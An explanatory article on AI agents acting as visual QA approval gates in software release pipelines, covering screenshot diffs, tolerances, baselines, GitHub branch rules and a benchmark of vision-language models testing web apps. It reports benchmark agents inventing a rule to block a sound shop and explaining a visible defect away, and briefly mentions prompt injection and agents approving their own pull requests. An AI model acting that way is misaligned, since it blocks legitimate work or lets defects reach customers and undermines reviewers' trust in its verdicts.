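# AI agents as approval gates for user-interface changes in software release pipelines

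## What a visual QA gate is and where it sits in a release pipeline

A visual quality-assurance (QA) gate is a required check in a software release pipeline that passes or blocks a change based on how the user interface looks and behaves. The release pipeline is the series of automatic and human steps that a change goes through between its author and the public. People used to check how a page looked by opening it in a browser before release. Software teams have begun to give this job to AI agents, which examine screenshots of the changed screens, judge them against the purpose of the change, and then pass the change, block it, or escalate it to a person.

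### From pull request to production

Suppose a web shop wants a discount-code field on its checkout page. A person or a coding agent (an AI model that uses tools to write code) builds the field on a branch, a separate version of the code that customers don't use. Once the field works, the author opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) distinguish five roles of a pull request: it groups changes for integration, gives reviewers a place to inspect them, preserves the reasons for a decision, records who proposed and who approved the changes, and lets outsiders contribute. The record of who proposed and who approved matters most for a gate.

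Once the pull request is open, a continuous-integration (CI) service automatically builds the branch and runs the test suite. A hosting company also builds a preview deployment, a temporary running copy of the application at its own web address, where reviewers can try the new checkout page while customers still use the old one. Netlify's documentation page *Deploy Previews* describes the same kind of preview for changes that an AI agent makes on request in Netlify's dashboard. The CI service and the hosting company post their results on the pull request as status checks. Reviewers read the code, perhaps open the preview, and approve. Someone then merges the pull request. Under the default settings described in Vercel's *Environments*, the merge triggers the production deployment, and the shop's public address points to the new version once the build succeeds.

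With those defaults, the merge is the last place to stop a bad change, but a team can add an approval step before production. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes how a team can list up to six people or groups, one of which must approve before the deployment proceeds. The team can also bar whoever started the deployment from approving it, and can let a third-party service approve deployments automatically, a feature still in public preview. A visual gate could sit at either point, but the AI products described below work before the merge.

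Customers often receive a different build from the one reviewers inspected. When a team promotes a preview to production, Vercel rebuilds it with the production settings, such as database addresses and keys. Teams that want to release the same build they inspected can stage a production deployment and promote it without a rebuild, though tests on it may then touch real services and data. On Netlify, a preview's address stays the same while its content changes with every new push to the pull request, so a gate that opens that address may inspect one version and approve another. Only the permalink of a particular deployment always shows the same content.

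### What makes a check required

An administrator can make a status check required by listing it in a rule for the main branch. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, nobody can then merge until the check has a status of successful, skipped or neutral. Without such a rule, anyone with the right to merge can ignore a failed visual comparison.

GitHub can treat a visual gate that never ran as one that passed. GitHub's *Status checks* confirms that a skipped job reports success and does not hold up a merge, even where the check is required. However, if a filter on file paths skips a whole workflow, its checks stay pending and the merge waits. If a condition inside the workflow skips a single job, the job reports success. A job that depends on a failed job is also skipped and may not block the merge, as GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* explains.

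Other settings determine who can open the gate:

- By default any person or integration with write permission can set the state of any check. A team can instead accept the result only from one particular app.
- A pass counts only for the latest commit, so new code needs a new pass.
- Administrators can bypass the rules unless the team switches that off.
- For approving reviews, as distinct from checks, a team can demand that someone other than the last person to push has approved, or cancel old approvals whenever the code changes.

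These matter more once software agents have write permission and both write and approve code. In an all-human team, they look like routine administration.

### Why a page can break while every test passes

Most automated tests are functional. They check that a button exists, that a click works and that the server answers, but not whether the button is visible, in the right place or the right colour. Greg Bergé's *Visual Testing for AI Coding Agents* gives an example of how large this gap can be. (Bergé co-founded Argos, which sells visual testing, so he has an interest in the gap being large.) A coding agent is asked to fix the spacing on one page and edits a style class that forty pages share. The edit fixes that page, but on the others a price may run outside its box or a heading may overlap a paragraph. Every button still responds, so every functional test passes on all forty pages. Visual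 bugs "don't throw errors, they just look wrong", according to *Visual Regression Testing*, the manual of the open testing tool Vitest.

Visual regression testing is meant to close this gap. *Beyond Pixel Diffs* (Zhang, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard practice. On every change, the pipeline takes new screenshots of the interface and compares each with its baseline, the last approved screenshot of the same screen. The computed difference between the two images is called the diff, a word programmers also use for a line-by-line comparison of code. A person then reviews every flagged difference and decides whether it is an intended update or a regression, where something that was right is now wrong.

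In Vitest, for example, a visual test has no baseline the first time it runs, so the tool saves the new screenshot, fails the test and prompts the developer to check the image. If a later screenshot doesn't match the baseline, Vitest produces the old image, the new image and, if the two have the same dimensions, a third with the differing pixels in red. When the change was intentional, the developer updates the baseline, and later screenshots are compared with the new version. A wrong approval therefore lets the fault through and makes it part of the baseline, so later comparisons won't flag it.

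A diff shows that something changed, but not whether it should have, since the new discount field and the displaced price both appear as red pixels. Pixel-by-pixel comparison also flags harmless variation in how a browser smooths the edges of letters, and Zhang and colleagues describe the result as large volumes of false alarms that people must work through at each release. One response is to accept this work. Sentry's *Catch visual regressions with Snapshots, now in beta* presents a gate that blocks a pull request on any visual change until someone confirms that the change was intentional. The other response is to have a machine judge whether the change was intentional.

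### The QA agent and how much it may decide

A visual QA agent uses a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text as input. According to *Don't Act Blindly* (2026), earlier agents for operating graphical interfaces needed the page's underlying structure, such as its HTML, while recent models can find a button or a field from the raw screenshot. The QA agent combines such a model with tools, including a browser, screenshots, and the results of the comparison. It also needs information about what the change is meant to do, which usually comes from the pull request's description and the code.

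Bergé argues that the model should interpret diffs and never replace them. A pixel comparison always gives the same result for the same input, whereas a model comparing two screenshots might disregard a twelve-pixel shift. This is a vendor's argument for its own design, but the reasoning is sound because a fixed comparison at least records what changed, however the agent interprets it.

Teams give the agent one of three degrees of authority, which Bergé sets out as a spectrum.

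At the lowest level, the agent summarises the visual changes on the pull request, and a person decides whether to approve them. The Visual Review Agent from BrowserStack, a testing company, works this way on its review screen. It can label a change as not matching the pull request's summary, but the label doesn't approve or reject the change.

An agent with more authority approves clear cases and escalates the rest to people. Its approval can release code that no person has looked at, so the definition of "clear" is the most important part of this arrangement.

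The coding agent may also repair its own change before a person reviews it. It reads the diffs, finds what it broke, fixes it and pushes again. Argos' *Product quality for the age of AI agents* shows an agent adding a promotional-code field to a checkout, finding that a price tag now overflows its card on mobile screens, fixing the overflow and waiting for a person to approve the change. But Bergé's article also describes a workflow in which the agent that wrote the code compares the diffs with its own intent and submits the approval itself. Argos requires a personal access token for this, a credential that belongs to a user's account. The branch rules described above determine whether such an approval permits a merge.

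Product documentation can be unclear about whether a person or the agent approves a change, so it is worth reading closely. BrowserStack's *Visual Testing Plugin for AI coding agents* describes a beta product that passes expected changes, sends likely bugs back to the coding agent for up to three rounds of repair, and escalates ambiguous differences. The page states that a person confirms every approval, but further down it states that the plugin automatically approves a build that is fully clean. A team that relied on the first statement might give the plugin more authority than it intended.

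### Why teams use agents for this

The main reason is volume. Treude and Baltes cite GitHub's report that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. They also cite Faros AI, a developer analytics vendor, which compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI adoption across 22,000 developers. It found that the median time in review rose by 441.5% and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Treude and Baltes add a fair warning that the 31.3% figure comes from pull-request records, so a review that took place in a conversation with an agent would count as no review.

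Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Among those who could compare, 56% found it harder to keep up with code reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% found it easier. Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who didn't, probably because the pressure to keep up led them to use it.

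That survey covers code review in general, and interface changes take extra work to review. A reviewer can read a code change in the pull request, but to judge how a page looks, someone has to open it at several screen sizes and click around. Bergé's observation that "nobody pulls every branch" is hard to dispute. Without a QA agent, interface changes may often get no inspection at all. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that many AI-written pull requests receive no review, and that automated agents already do a substantial part of the reviewing on the others.

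### Wrong verdicts and verdict integrity

A gate can make two kinds of error. It gives a false pass when it passes a change with a defect the team meant it to catch, and a false block when it blocks a change with no such defect. Both errors therefore depend on what the team meant the gate to catch. For example, Vitest's manual describes a table of purchases that appears in a new order. The screenshot cannot show whether someone has just introduced the sorting or just broken it. If the team left that question to functional tests, passing the change is not a false pass, even if the sorting is broken. Escalation counts as neither error, so a gate could avoid both by escalating every change, but it would then save nobody any work.

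To decide whether to trust the gate, a team needs to consider verdict integrity as well as error counts. A verdict has integrity if it follows from true evidence about the exact build the team will release, judged by rules the change's author could not alter. A correct verdict can still lack integrity. For example, an author might persuade the agent to pass a page that happens to be sound. This doesn't harm customers, but the same persuasion might work on a defective page.

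The simplest integrity failure is a missed defect, where the agent's verdict does not follow from accurate evidence. For example, the agent might pass a page whose price extends outside its box, even though the screenshots are genuine, the build is the right one, and nobody has interfered.

It also fails when the author influences the approval, even without malice. In BrowserStack's workflow, the plugin drafts the statement of visual intent from the author's working session, then evaluates the differences against that statement. In a Vitest project, the baseline images and the tolerance for differing pixels are stored in the repository, so a pull request that breaks a page can also replace its baseline image. A coding agent that holds a token for submitting reviews can approve its own work.

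An outsider can compromise the gate through its inputs, its credentials or the build. A page may contain text or images that the agent wrongly treats as instructions, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Someone who steals the right token can post a pass without any inspection. An attacker can also alter the build between the inspection and the release.

These failures need different remedies. A better model will miss fewer defects, but it won't protect against a stolen token or stop a coding agent with permission to approve its own pull request from merging a broken page.

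## Running one check from pull request to verdict

Before the QA agent looks at anything, the team decides what data fills the page, which screens the pipeline captures and how much difference it tolerates. Any of these decisions can make a defect impossible to find. In an invented example, the web shop with the new discount-code field has a test suite of 120 screens, counting guest checkout and signed-in checkout separately. The pipeline captures every screen at phone, tablet and desktop width, so one run produces 360 screenshots.

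The change has a defect that its author hasn't noticed. The guest checkout has an account sign-up banner at the bottom of the screen. At phone width, the new field pushes the order total behind that banner. The page is too short to scroll, so guests on phones cannot see the total.

### Building the preview and fixing the test data

The run begins when the pipeline builds the commit under review and starts a copy of the shop. The team must choose where to take the screenshots. Argos takes them in the browser that already runs the team's tests. Percy, BrowserStack's visual testing product, re-renders a copy of the page's structure on its own servers, according to Sfez in *AI Visual Testing in 2026*. Sfez, who co-founded Argos with Bergé, objects that rendering the page again adds another source of unexplained differences. Vitest's manual favours cloud browsers or containers because they give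 every developer the same environment. A gate that runs only in CI already provides this, so Sfez's objection matters more there.

Next, the pipeline loads fixed test data. If the home page displayed today's offers, every run would produce differences unrelated to the code. Argos therefore advises using a stable dataset, and the shop uses the same customer, basket and date each time. A team can also mask changing content by covering it before the comparison, but fixed data is better where possible because it keeps that part of the page in the comparison.

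But a gate that uses fixed data tests only that data. If the basket holds two products with short names, the test won't show how a long name or a four-digit price affects the layout. Agentiqa, which sells agents that test real pages, says its approach finds faults in conditions that include dates, currencies and long strings. A team can get part of that benefit by adding a few baskets with such values to its fixed data.

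### Choosing screens, widths and states

Playwright, Microsoft's tool for controlling a browser from code, captures only the visible part of a page by default, according to Playwright's *PageAssertions*. The check misses anything further down unless the team requests a full-page capture.

A gate for checkout needs screenshots of whole screens as well as single components. Vitest's manual recommends capturing single components, such as a product card, because a picture of the whole page also picks up unrelated changes. Component screenshots suit a library of buttons and forms, but in the shop they would miss the defect, which appears only when the order summary and the banner are on the same phone screen.

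The team must also decide which states to capture. Before changing a toolbar in their own product, Sentry's developers had a coding agent add screenshots of each of its states, because the existing tests covered only some. Covering more themes, languages or widths multiplies the number of screenshots, but three widths won't reveal a layout that breaks between phone and tablet size.

Cost limits how many screens a team can check. In *Local visual regression testing*, Ricciuti (2026) looked at Actual Budget, an open-source finance application whose pipeline takes about 440 screenshots per run. Its pull requests had roughly doubled since 2023–24, to about 140, and about 40% were labeled as involving AI. Those had a median of four commits, compared with two for human contributors, and each push triggers another run. Ricciuti estimates that this growth would raise the bill from about $490 to $1,600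 with Chromatic, a visual testing service, and from about $3,300 to $8,300 with Percy. He calls this a back-of-the-napkin calculation and expects customers would negotiate discounts. Still, a team facing such an increase will probably stop capturing some screens, and the gate will then miss any defects on them.

### Making the screenshots stable

The same page can produce different screenshots if the browser is still loading a font or playing an animation. Playwright takes screenshots until two in a row are identical, then compares the last one with the baseline. It also hides the text cursor and stops animations that use the browser's standard methods, skipping finite ones to their final state and returning endless ones to their starting state.

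Text is harder to stabilise because Windows, macOS and Linux draw letters differently. Argos says browser settings reduce these differences but don't remove them. The reliable solution is to capture the baseline and the new screenshot on the same kind of machine with the same browser version.

Argos' publications give conflicting accounts of how its software waits for a page to load. Sfez and Bergé both write that it waits until the network is idle. But the documentation page *Wait for loading* states that the software doesn't wait for network requests to finish. It waits for fonts, images and any visible element that the developers have marked as busy. A team that relied on the two articles might capture the checkout before the server had returned the order total. The documentation is the safer guide, so the shop's developers should mark the total as busy while it loads.

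Stabilisation also removes evidence of real faults. In *Let your AI agent capture its changes with the Playwright CLI*, Deschryver (2026) reports that his team first asked for screenshots with each pull request and later added recordings. The recordings exposed faults that a still image can miss, such as a flash of empty content or keyboard focus that jumps around the page.

Some content changes between screenshots whatever the team does, so teams usually hide it. Playwright can cover chosen elements with a pink box in both the baseline and the new screenshot, so that area never differs, according to Hyperping's guide. It can also apply an extra stylesheet during capture. Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation sites, recommends such a stylesheet to hide embedded frames and profile pictures that load unpredictably.

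Suppose the shop's marketing staff reword the account banner every week. A developer tired of false alarms might add the banner to that stylesheet. The screenshots would then show the order total in full, and the gate would pass a page where no guest on a phone can read the total. A pink box in the banner's place would at least have covered the total visibly. Teams should be wary of hiding anything that can overlap other content.

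### Computing the diff and setting tolerances

The tool can compare screenshots pixel by pixel or use a measure closer to human perception, as *What Are Developers Actually Discussing When Visual Regression Tests Fail?* (2026) notes. Either way, it needs tolerances for how much a pixel's colour can differ before the pixel counts as changed, and for how many pixels can change before the tool reports a difference.

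In its published method, Argos aligns two images at the top-left corner without scaling them, then compares them twice, at different sensitivities. The first comparison ignores small colour differences and counts only if at least 20 pixels have changed, or 0.02% of the image if that is fewer. The second picks up faint colour shifts but counts only if they cover at least 3% of the image. Argos ignores differences in how the browser smooths edges. If neither comparison counts, it reports the screenshot as unchanged.

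The table applies the published settings to a phone screenshot of 390 by 844 pixels (329,160 in total). The element sizes are invented.

| Setting | Allowance on the phone screenshot | A change that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Argos' default minimum | Fewer than 20 pixels | A comma in a price becomes a decimal point |
| Argos' default for faint colours | Less than 3%, about 9,875 pixels | A payment button of 200 × 44 pixels fades slightly |
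| Vitest's sample configuration | 1%, about 3,290 pixels | An order total of 80 × 20 pixels disappears |
| Vitest's suggestion for text-heavy elements, applied to a whole screen | 10%, about 32,900 pixels | A full-width banner 80 pixels tall appears |

Argos' default settings ignore some changed pixels, so they can hide a change, despite Sfez's claim that a pixel-accurate engine "physically cannot hide a change from you". The defaults are sensible, and a team can set the tolerance to zero for an important screen so that every changed pixel counts except those from edge smoothing. But a tolerance that sounds strict as a percentage can still be large enough to miss a changed price, so a team should convert its tolerances into pixels and compare them with the smallest thing customers need to read.

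Teams also ignore recurring differences, most crudely by excluding a region. Argos (2025) warns that this suppresses every later change there, however serious. *Review Workflow*, from the testing company Sauce Labs, recommends defining ignored regions in code because they can then follow an element when its size changes. A hand-drawn rectangle stays in place and may end up covering different content.

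A narrower method is to ignore one particular change. Argos' *Flaky test detection* describes a fingerprint computed from the shape of a diff. Once a change is ignored, Argos also ignores any later diff on the same test with the same fingerprint. Argos says this never hides a new regression elsewhere in the screenshot. A new fault in the same place is more likely to be missed, because it might produce a diff of similar shape.

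Argos can also ignore a change automatically, and by default does so once the change has appeared three times within seven days in builds it approved automatically. Argos' *Auto-ignore flaky changes* (2026) announced that the feature is active on all projects. The pull request shows how many screenshots fall under such rules. Argos' *Ignored changes* recommends removing rules that no longer match anything, since they have become blind spots. Ignoring changes is in some tension with the company's argument that teams should fix unstable pages at the source, and a team could reasonably turn off auto-ignore for a gate on checkout pages.

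### Comparing page structure as well

A team can compare a page's structure as well as its appearance. Browsers give screen readers an accessibility tree, which is an outline of the page's headings, links and buttons. Playwright's *Snapshot testing* explains how to check this outline against a stored template. The outline is text, so changes to fonts and colours don't affect it, and checking it can expose faults that don't show in a screenshot, such as a button that has lost its label. Sauce Labs can also compare HTML, styles, positions and dimensions, but this is off by default.

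If the agent checked the shop's page using only the accessibility tree, it would miss that the banner covers the order total. The total is still in the page's code, so it is still in the tree, and a screen reader would read it aloud. The agent needs a screenshot to detect the overlap.

*Fragility of Layout-Based and Visual GUI Test Scripts*, a 2019 study, found a similar case when it ran both kinds of test on successive releases of one mobile application. Its screenshot-based test detected a missing element in a dropdown menu because the test compared the whole menu. That was the only display defect the visual tests found, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't measure it. Software Mansion, a software company with its own comparison tool, advises agents to use the accessibility tree, logs and network record along with screenshots. The extra sources add little overhead, and each can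 reveal faults the others miss.

### Giving the agent the diffs and the intent

In the shop, 346 screenshots match their baselines and 14 differ. The QA agent receives those 14. For each one, it needs the baseline, the new screenshot, an image of the changed pixels and information about the screen. Sentry's tool supplies roughly the same things to an agent. The QA agent also gets the code and the pull request's description, "Add a discount-code field to the checkout page".

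The full images can reveal changes that the highlights leave out. When a new element pushes a page down, almost every pixel below it changes, so Argos can set apart blocks that have only moved and highlight what is new. The account banner looks the same before and after the change. With moved blocks set apart, the highlights might cover only the discount field and leave the missing total unmarked. An agent can notice the missing line of text by comparing the two full screens, but could miss it if it looks only at the highlights.

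The verdict also depends on what the agent is asked to check. According to BrowserStack's *Visual Review Agent*, Percy's agent sorts changes into "irregular" ones that look like bugs, with stretched images or overlapping text, and "valid" ones that look deliberate. The phone checkout might count as valid and also earn the label for matching the pull request's summary, because nothing on it looks squashed and it has the discount field the author promised. The shop therefore also instructs the agent to check whether anything the customer needs has disappeared since the baseline.

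Using that question, the agent judges 11 of the changes intended and one defective. These 12 show the field on four checkout screens at three widths, and the defective one is the guest checkout on a phone. The other two changes are on the gift-card page, where the input boxes are now four pixels taller at tablet and desktop width. They look fine, but the pull request doesn't mention gift cards, so the agent marks them unclear.

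### Letting the agent operate the page

The agent opens the preview and tries the discount code, because screenshots cannot show whether the code works. Deschryver describes a coding agent that does this in his project by reading the accessibility tree as text. Each element in the tree has a short reference, such as "e8", which the agent uses to fill in boxes and click. It takes screenshots of the important states and checks them before attaching them to the pull request.

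A team can script the agent's path or let it explore. A scripted path is the same every time, so runs can be compared, but it tests nothing outside that path. Exploration may find a fault nobody thought to test for, though a clean result means little unless the agent records where it went. The shop uses both. A script buys one item with a valid discount code and checks that the total falls. The agent may then spend a few minutes exploring whatever the pull request touches. It tries an invalid code, because no screenshot in the suite shows one being rejected.

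*WebTestPilot* (2026) also points out that a long test depends on correct reasoning at every step, so small inconsistencies can make the final verdict unstable. If a model judged each step correctly 98% of the time, and errors were independent, it would get all ten steps of a test right only about 82% of the time. To address this, WebTestPilot turns the state of the page into structured symbols, which the model uses to write conditions that ordinary software can check.

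This is the common approach in research on test oracles, the means by which a test decides whether a result is right. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviewed 83 studies. In 65 of them, the model writes something that another mechanism then checks, and in 16 the model itself is the judge. In the other two, the model validates an oracle that came from another source. The shop can take the majority approach by having the agent, once it has found the hidden total, write a test that fails whenever another element covers the total at phone width. Later checks for that fault then don't need a model.

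### The dispute over what should decide

Companies that sell these tools disagree about how much the model should decide. Sfez distinguishes two kinds of product called "AI visual testing". In the first, a model decides which differences are meaningful and hides the rest. His example is Applitools, a competitor. In the second, a fixed comparison produces the diffs and an agent judges whether they match the pull request.

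Argos sells the second kind, and Sfez adds practical reasons to Bergé's case for a fixed comparison. With one, a vendor's model update cannot change the evidence, and a developer can trace a false alarm to an unstable page or a particular threshold. Sfez worries most about a filter that suppresses a real regression, because the reviewer never sees it. He concedes that a company with hundreds of old, noisy tests in environments it doesn't control would reduce the noise faster with a model in the comparison.

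BrowserStack's documentation describes Percy as only partly deterministic, although Sfez counts it among the deterministic tools. Percy computes an ordinary diff, and then its agent filters out the differences it treats as noise and classifies the rest. A reviewer can display the filtered-out differences in purple boxes and see the standard comparison in another panel. This is reasonable for a person who can look at both, but in an automatic gate, the QA agent should receive the unfiltered list.

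Percy's filter works only on comparisons less than 13,500 pixels tall, may be unavailable when the changes are very numerous or very large, and stops working on a screenshot where someone has drawn a region or adjusted the sensitivity. A team might therefore get filtered results for some screens and raw results for others in the same build.

Argos' position is better for a gate because the fixed diff remains available after a failure, so the team can see what the agent was shown and run another model on the same evidence. This is a narrower reason than Sfez gives. He writes that a person can look at the same diff and overrule the agent if it gets a judgement wrong. But when the agent approves changes alone, nobody sees the diff it misjudged, just as nobody sees a difference that a filter discarded.

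Agentic testing products give the model the most freedom. HackerNoon's *What is Agentic Testing?*, an article by the testing company QA.tech, describes an agent that receives a goal, such as buying a hoodie, then repeatedly observes the page, decides on an action, performs it and evaluates the result. The test passes if the agent achieves the goal. Because the test doesn't specify individual clicks, it still works after a designer moves a button.

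The article presents the agent's habit of closing anything unexpected that gets in its way as an advantage, but in the shop it would be a serious weakness. If the account banner has a close button, the agent might dismiss it, complete the purchase and pass a page that hides the price from everyone who leaves the banner open, because the goal "buy the item" doesn't include being able to see the price. Agentiqa also admits that tools of this kind can miss small colour changes and slight shifts in position. QA.tech itself reports that most of the teams it talks to use scripts for details and agents for broad user flows. That division makes sense for a gate too.

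The vendors' figures do not establish which approach works best. Percy shows how many differences it filtered out of each build and estimates the review time saved, but a wrongly discarded defect would count as time saved. Sfez says that stable screenshots leave "very little" noise for a model to remove, but gives no measurement. QA.tech claims returns of up to 529% without naming the companies. Zhang and colleagues consider the separation of meaningful regressions from visual noise broadly underexplored, so a team has to compare the approaches on its own pages, starting from published benchmark results.

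### Recording the verdict

The shop's rules combine the agent's judgements into one verdict. Any defective change blocks the pull request. If no change is defective but at least one is unclear, the gate escalates the pull request to a person. It passes the pull request only when every change is intended and every check has run.

The last condition prevents technical failures from counting as success. *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* (2025) uses a similar scheme for agents that carry out written tests. A test fails if a condition is false, and is inconclusive if an error occurs or an action has no visible effect. A gate should escalate inconclusive results.

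For the discount-code change, the record looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Build | Commit identifier and permanent address of the deployment that the pipeline captured |
| Stated intent | "Add a discount-code field to the checkout page" |
| Rules | Versions of the model and its instructions; tolerances; masked areas and ignored changes |
| Coverage | 120 screens at 3 widths; 360 of 360 screenshots captured; 346 unchanged, 14 changed |
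| Intended: 11 | Discount field on four checkout screens at three widths, except guest checkout on a phone |
| Unclear: 2 | Gift-card page, tablet and desktop: input boxes four pixels taller, no mention in the pull request |
| Defective: 1 | Guest checkout, phone: order total sits behind the account banner and the page doesn't scroll |
| Evidence | Baseline, new screenshot and diff for all 14 changes; recording of the agent's visit to the preview |
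| Actions on the page | Valid code lowered the total; invalid code produced an error message |
| Not checked | Other browsers and widths; animations; real customer data |
| Verdict | **Block** |

A reader can check the entry for the defect in a few seconds by opening two pictures. The entry listing what the agent did not check keeps anyone from assuming that a later pass covers those items. The model's written explanation is useful but cannot replace the pictures, because a model can describe a screen wrongly and still sound convincing.

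The pipeline then has to translate the verdict into a status check. "Block" is easy to translate, but GitHub has no "escalate" status. A team might use "neutral" instead because nothing has definitely failed, but GitHub allows a merge when a required check is neutral, so the unclear change would get through. Sauce Labs' *Continuous Integration* describes a setup that avoids this. The tests don't fail when screenshots differ, but a later step checks the review status and fails if nobody has approved the changes.

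### Updating the baseline

The block leaves the shop's baselines unchanged. The author moves the banner and pushes a new commit, and the pipeline repeats the run. A person reviews the gift-card page and accepts the taller boxes. Once the new commit passes the gate and someone merges it, the new screenshots can replace the baselines.

Tools differ in how much of this replacement they automate. Vitest's manual suggests a separate job that developers start by hand when they meant to change the interface, and that never runs on the main branch. Argos' *Baseline build* describes a more automatic method. For a pull request, Argos finds the commit where the branch split from the main code and searches back through the history from there for a suitable build. It excludes incomplete builds, builds with failed tests and builds that a reviewer has rejected.

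By default, Argos automatically approves builds on the main branch, so whatever passes the gate becomes the next baseline without further review. A team can turn this off and review those builds too, but Argos then stops collecting the data it uses to detect unstable tests. BrowserStack has a similar setting that requires approval for builds on the main branch. Separate approval makes sense for a few important screens, and the change's author should not have permission to give it.

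Shortcuts in the review screen can undo an earlier verdict. In Sauce Labs' tool, "Accept All" also accepts screenshots that someone has already rejected. If a reviewer rejected the phone checkout and later clicked "Accept All" to clear the remaining differences, the hidden total would become part of the baseline. "Accept Only New" is safer because it accepts only screenshots that have no baseline yet.

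New screens have no baseline to compare against, so they still need inspection. Sauce Labs marks them for review. Argos can also lack a baseline on an old project if the last suitable build is more than 5,000 commits back, which can happen when a test suite runs only after changes to certain files. Without a baseline, the agent has to judge the screen from a single picture.

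## How well current models find interface defects

The best models usually detect that a faulty application is faulty, but they miss more than half of the individual faults and reject many applications that have none. The most direct evidence comes from *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which asked 17 vision-language models for the kind of verdict a gate produces.

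### Verdicts on whole applications

The CATTest benchmark consists of 102 web applications, such as shops, games and data tools. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 built each one from a long list of requirements in a single attempt. The agent made enough mistakes that no bugs had to be planted. Human annotators and several AI models then searched the applications until they stopped finding new bugs. They confirmed 190 bugs in 79 applications and none in the other 23.

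The model under test gets a first screenshot of the application and a document describing its features. It writes scripts that operate a real browser, sees a new screenshot after each turn, and can take up to 250 turns. It finishes with a verdict of pass or not pass and a list of bugs.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest accuracy, at 83.33%. Its recall was 93.67%, which is the share of the faulty applications that it rejected. Its precision was 86.05%, which is the share of its rejections that were correct. The counts follow from these percentages:

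- It rejected 74 of the 79 faulty applications and wrongly passed 5.
- Since those 74 make up 86.05% of its rejections, it rejected 86 applications in all.
- The remaining 12 rejections were clean applications, so it wrongly blocked 12 of 23, or 52%.

The precision looks good only because CATTest has few clean applications. A gate that rejected every application would have 77.45% precision and accuracy. The 52% matters more for a team whose changes are mostly sound.

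Five wrong passes was also better than the model's average. Hong and colleagues ran it five times, and its recall averaged 89.87%, or about 8 wrong passes per run.

### Right verdicts for incomplete reasons

CATTest also scores each model on the share of known bugs it reports in each faulty application. On a clean application, a model gets full marks if it reports no bugs and zero otherwise. The overall score is the average over all 102 applications. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with only 42.57 out of 100.

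This score includes clean applications, so it overstates how well models that rarely report anything find defects. The last column of the table excludes clean applications, assuming that every pass came with an empty bug list. That column and the two columns of counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Faulty apps wrongly passed (of 79) | Clean apps wrongly blocked (of 23) | Bug-finding score | Known bugs found per faulty app |
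|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 12 | 42.57 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 11 | 41.55 | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 13 | 39.41 | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 13 | 36.49 | 34% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22 | 7 | 33.56 | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47 | 6 | 20.92 | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 19 | 17.58 | 18% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly passed the same number of applications, but GPT-5.4 found less than half as many bugs. It matched Opus on wrong passes by rejecting nearly every application. Comparing recall alone would make the two models look equally good at catching faults.

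Even 41% may be too high. Claude Opus 4.7 was one of the models that helped compile the list of known bugs, and the list omits any bug that everybody missed. Some of the reports that CATTest counts as false may therefore describe real bugs.

A correct rejection can still be dangerous if developers repair only the reported bugs, because others may remain. FlowWeave, a diagram editor in the benchmark, has four known bugs. Claude Opus 4.7 reported five problems, but only one matched a known bug, a menu command for deleting connections that did nothing. It also reported that deleting a box failed. Deletion worked, but the agent had never managed to select the box, because it missed a real bug that stops a single click from selecting anything.

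The verdict on FlowWeave was still right. Suppose a coding agent then works through the list of reported defects. It repairs the menu command, perhaps rewrites working deletion code, and submits the application again. The gate must now judge an application that still has three known bugs, all of which it missed the first time. In one of them, a box sticks to the cursor after the user drags it over the side panel.

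The 93.67% recall doesn't apply to this second check, because Hong and colleagues measured it on applications that still had their easiest bugs. The faulty applications had an average of 2.4 known bugs each, so a repair that removed 41% of them would leave about 1.4. A second run might find some of these, since results vary between runs. But if the agent missed a bug because it never tried a certain gesture, it will probably miss it again. A gate should therefore test a repaired change along different paths from the first check, and a team has good reason to have a person review a change that the gate blocked several times before passing.

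### Explaining faults away and inventing rules

Some misses are not caused by poor visual perception. One application shows a countdown on flipping cards, and a styling mistake makes every card display two digits, one on top of the other. The doubled digits were plainly visible in the screenshot. Claude Opus 4.7 read the page's text and found eight digits where there should have been four. It concluded that the cards were mid-flip, confirmed that a flip animation existed, and passed the application with no bugs.

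An agent can also block a sound application by reporting defects that aren't there. One agent blocked BloomBox, a gardening shop with no known bugs, over three complaints. After placing an order, it saw that the cart counter still showed seven items and decided that a shop must empty the cart at once. The cart was empty on the next page, but the agent kept the complaint and changed it to say that the cart emptied late. It also complained that long product names ended in an ellipsis and that the stock count hadn't fallen, though it noted that the unchanged count might be deliberate.

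Telling the model what the application is meant to do reduces both kinds of error. Without the feature document, Claude Opus 4.7's bug-finding score fell from an average of 40.64 to 27.17, and it blocked 17 of the 23 clean applications. Its recall barely changed, so a team that monitored only recall would not have noticed the drop. This strongly supports giving a QA agent more than the title of a pull request. But the document in CATTest comes from the developers' side, and in a real pipeline the author of a change could use such a document to excuse a fault.

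### Browser scripts, mouse control or code review

Hong and colleagues tested with Claude Opus 4.7 in three ways. In the first, the model wrote scripts that controlled the browser. In the second, it could use only the mouse and keyboard, as a customer would. In the third, it read the source code and never opened the application. The figures in the table are derived as before, with the total cost divided by 102.

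| Method | Faulty apps wrongly passed | Clean apps wrongly blocked | Known bugs found per faulty app | Time and cost per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser scripts | 5 | 12 | 41% | 9.1 minutes, $1.77 |
| Mouse and keyboard | 4 | 14 | 31% | 13.9 minutes, $3.05 |
| Code review alone | 1 | 23 | 46% | Not reported |

Models operate interfaces better with scripts than with a mouse because they often have trouble clicking a button when they have to find it by its position on the screen. Scripts also take less computation, since one script can perform several actions before the model needs to check the screen again.

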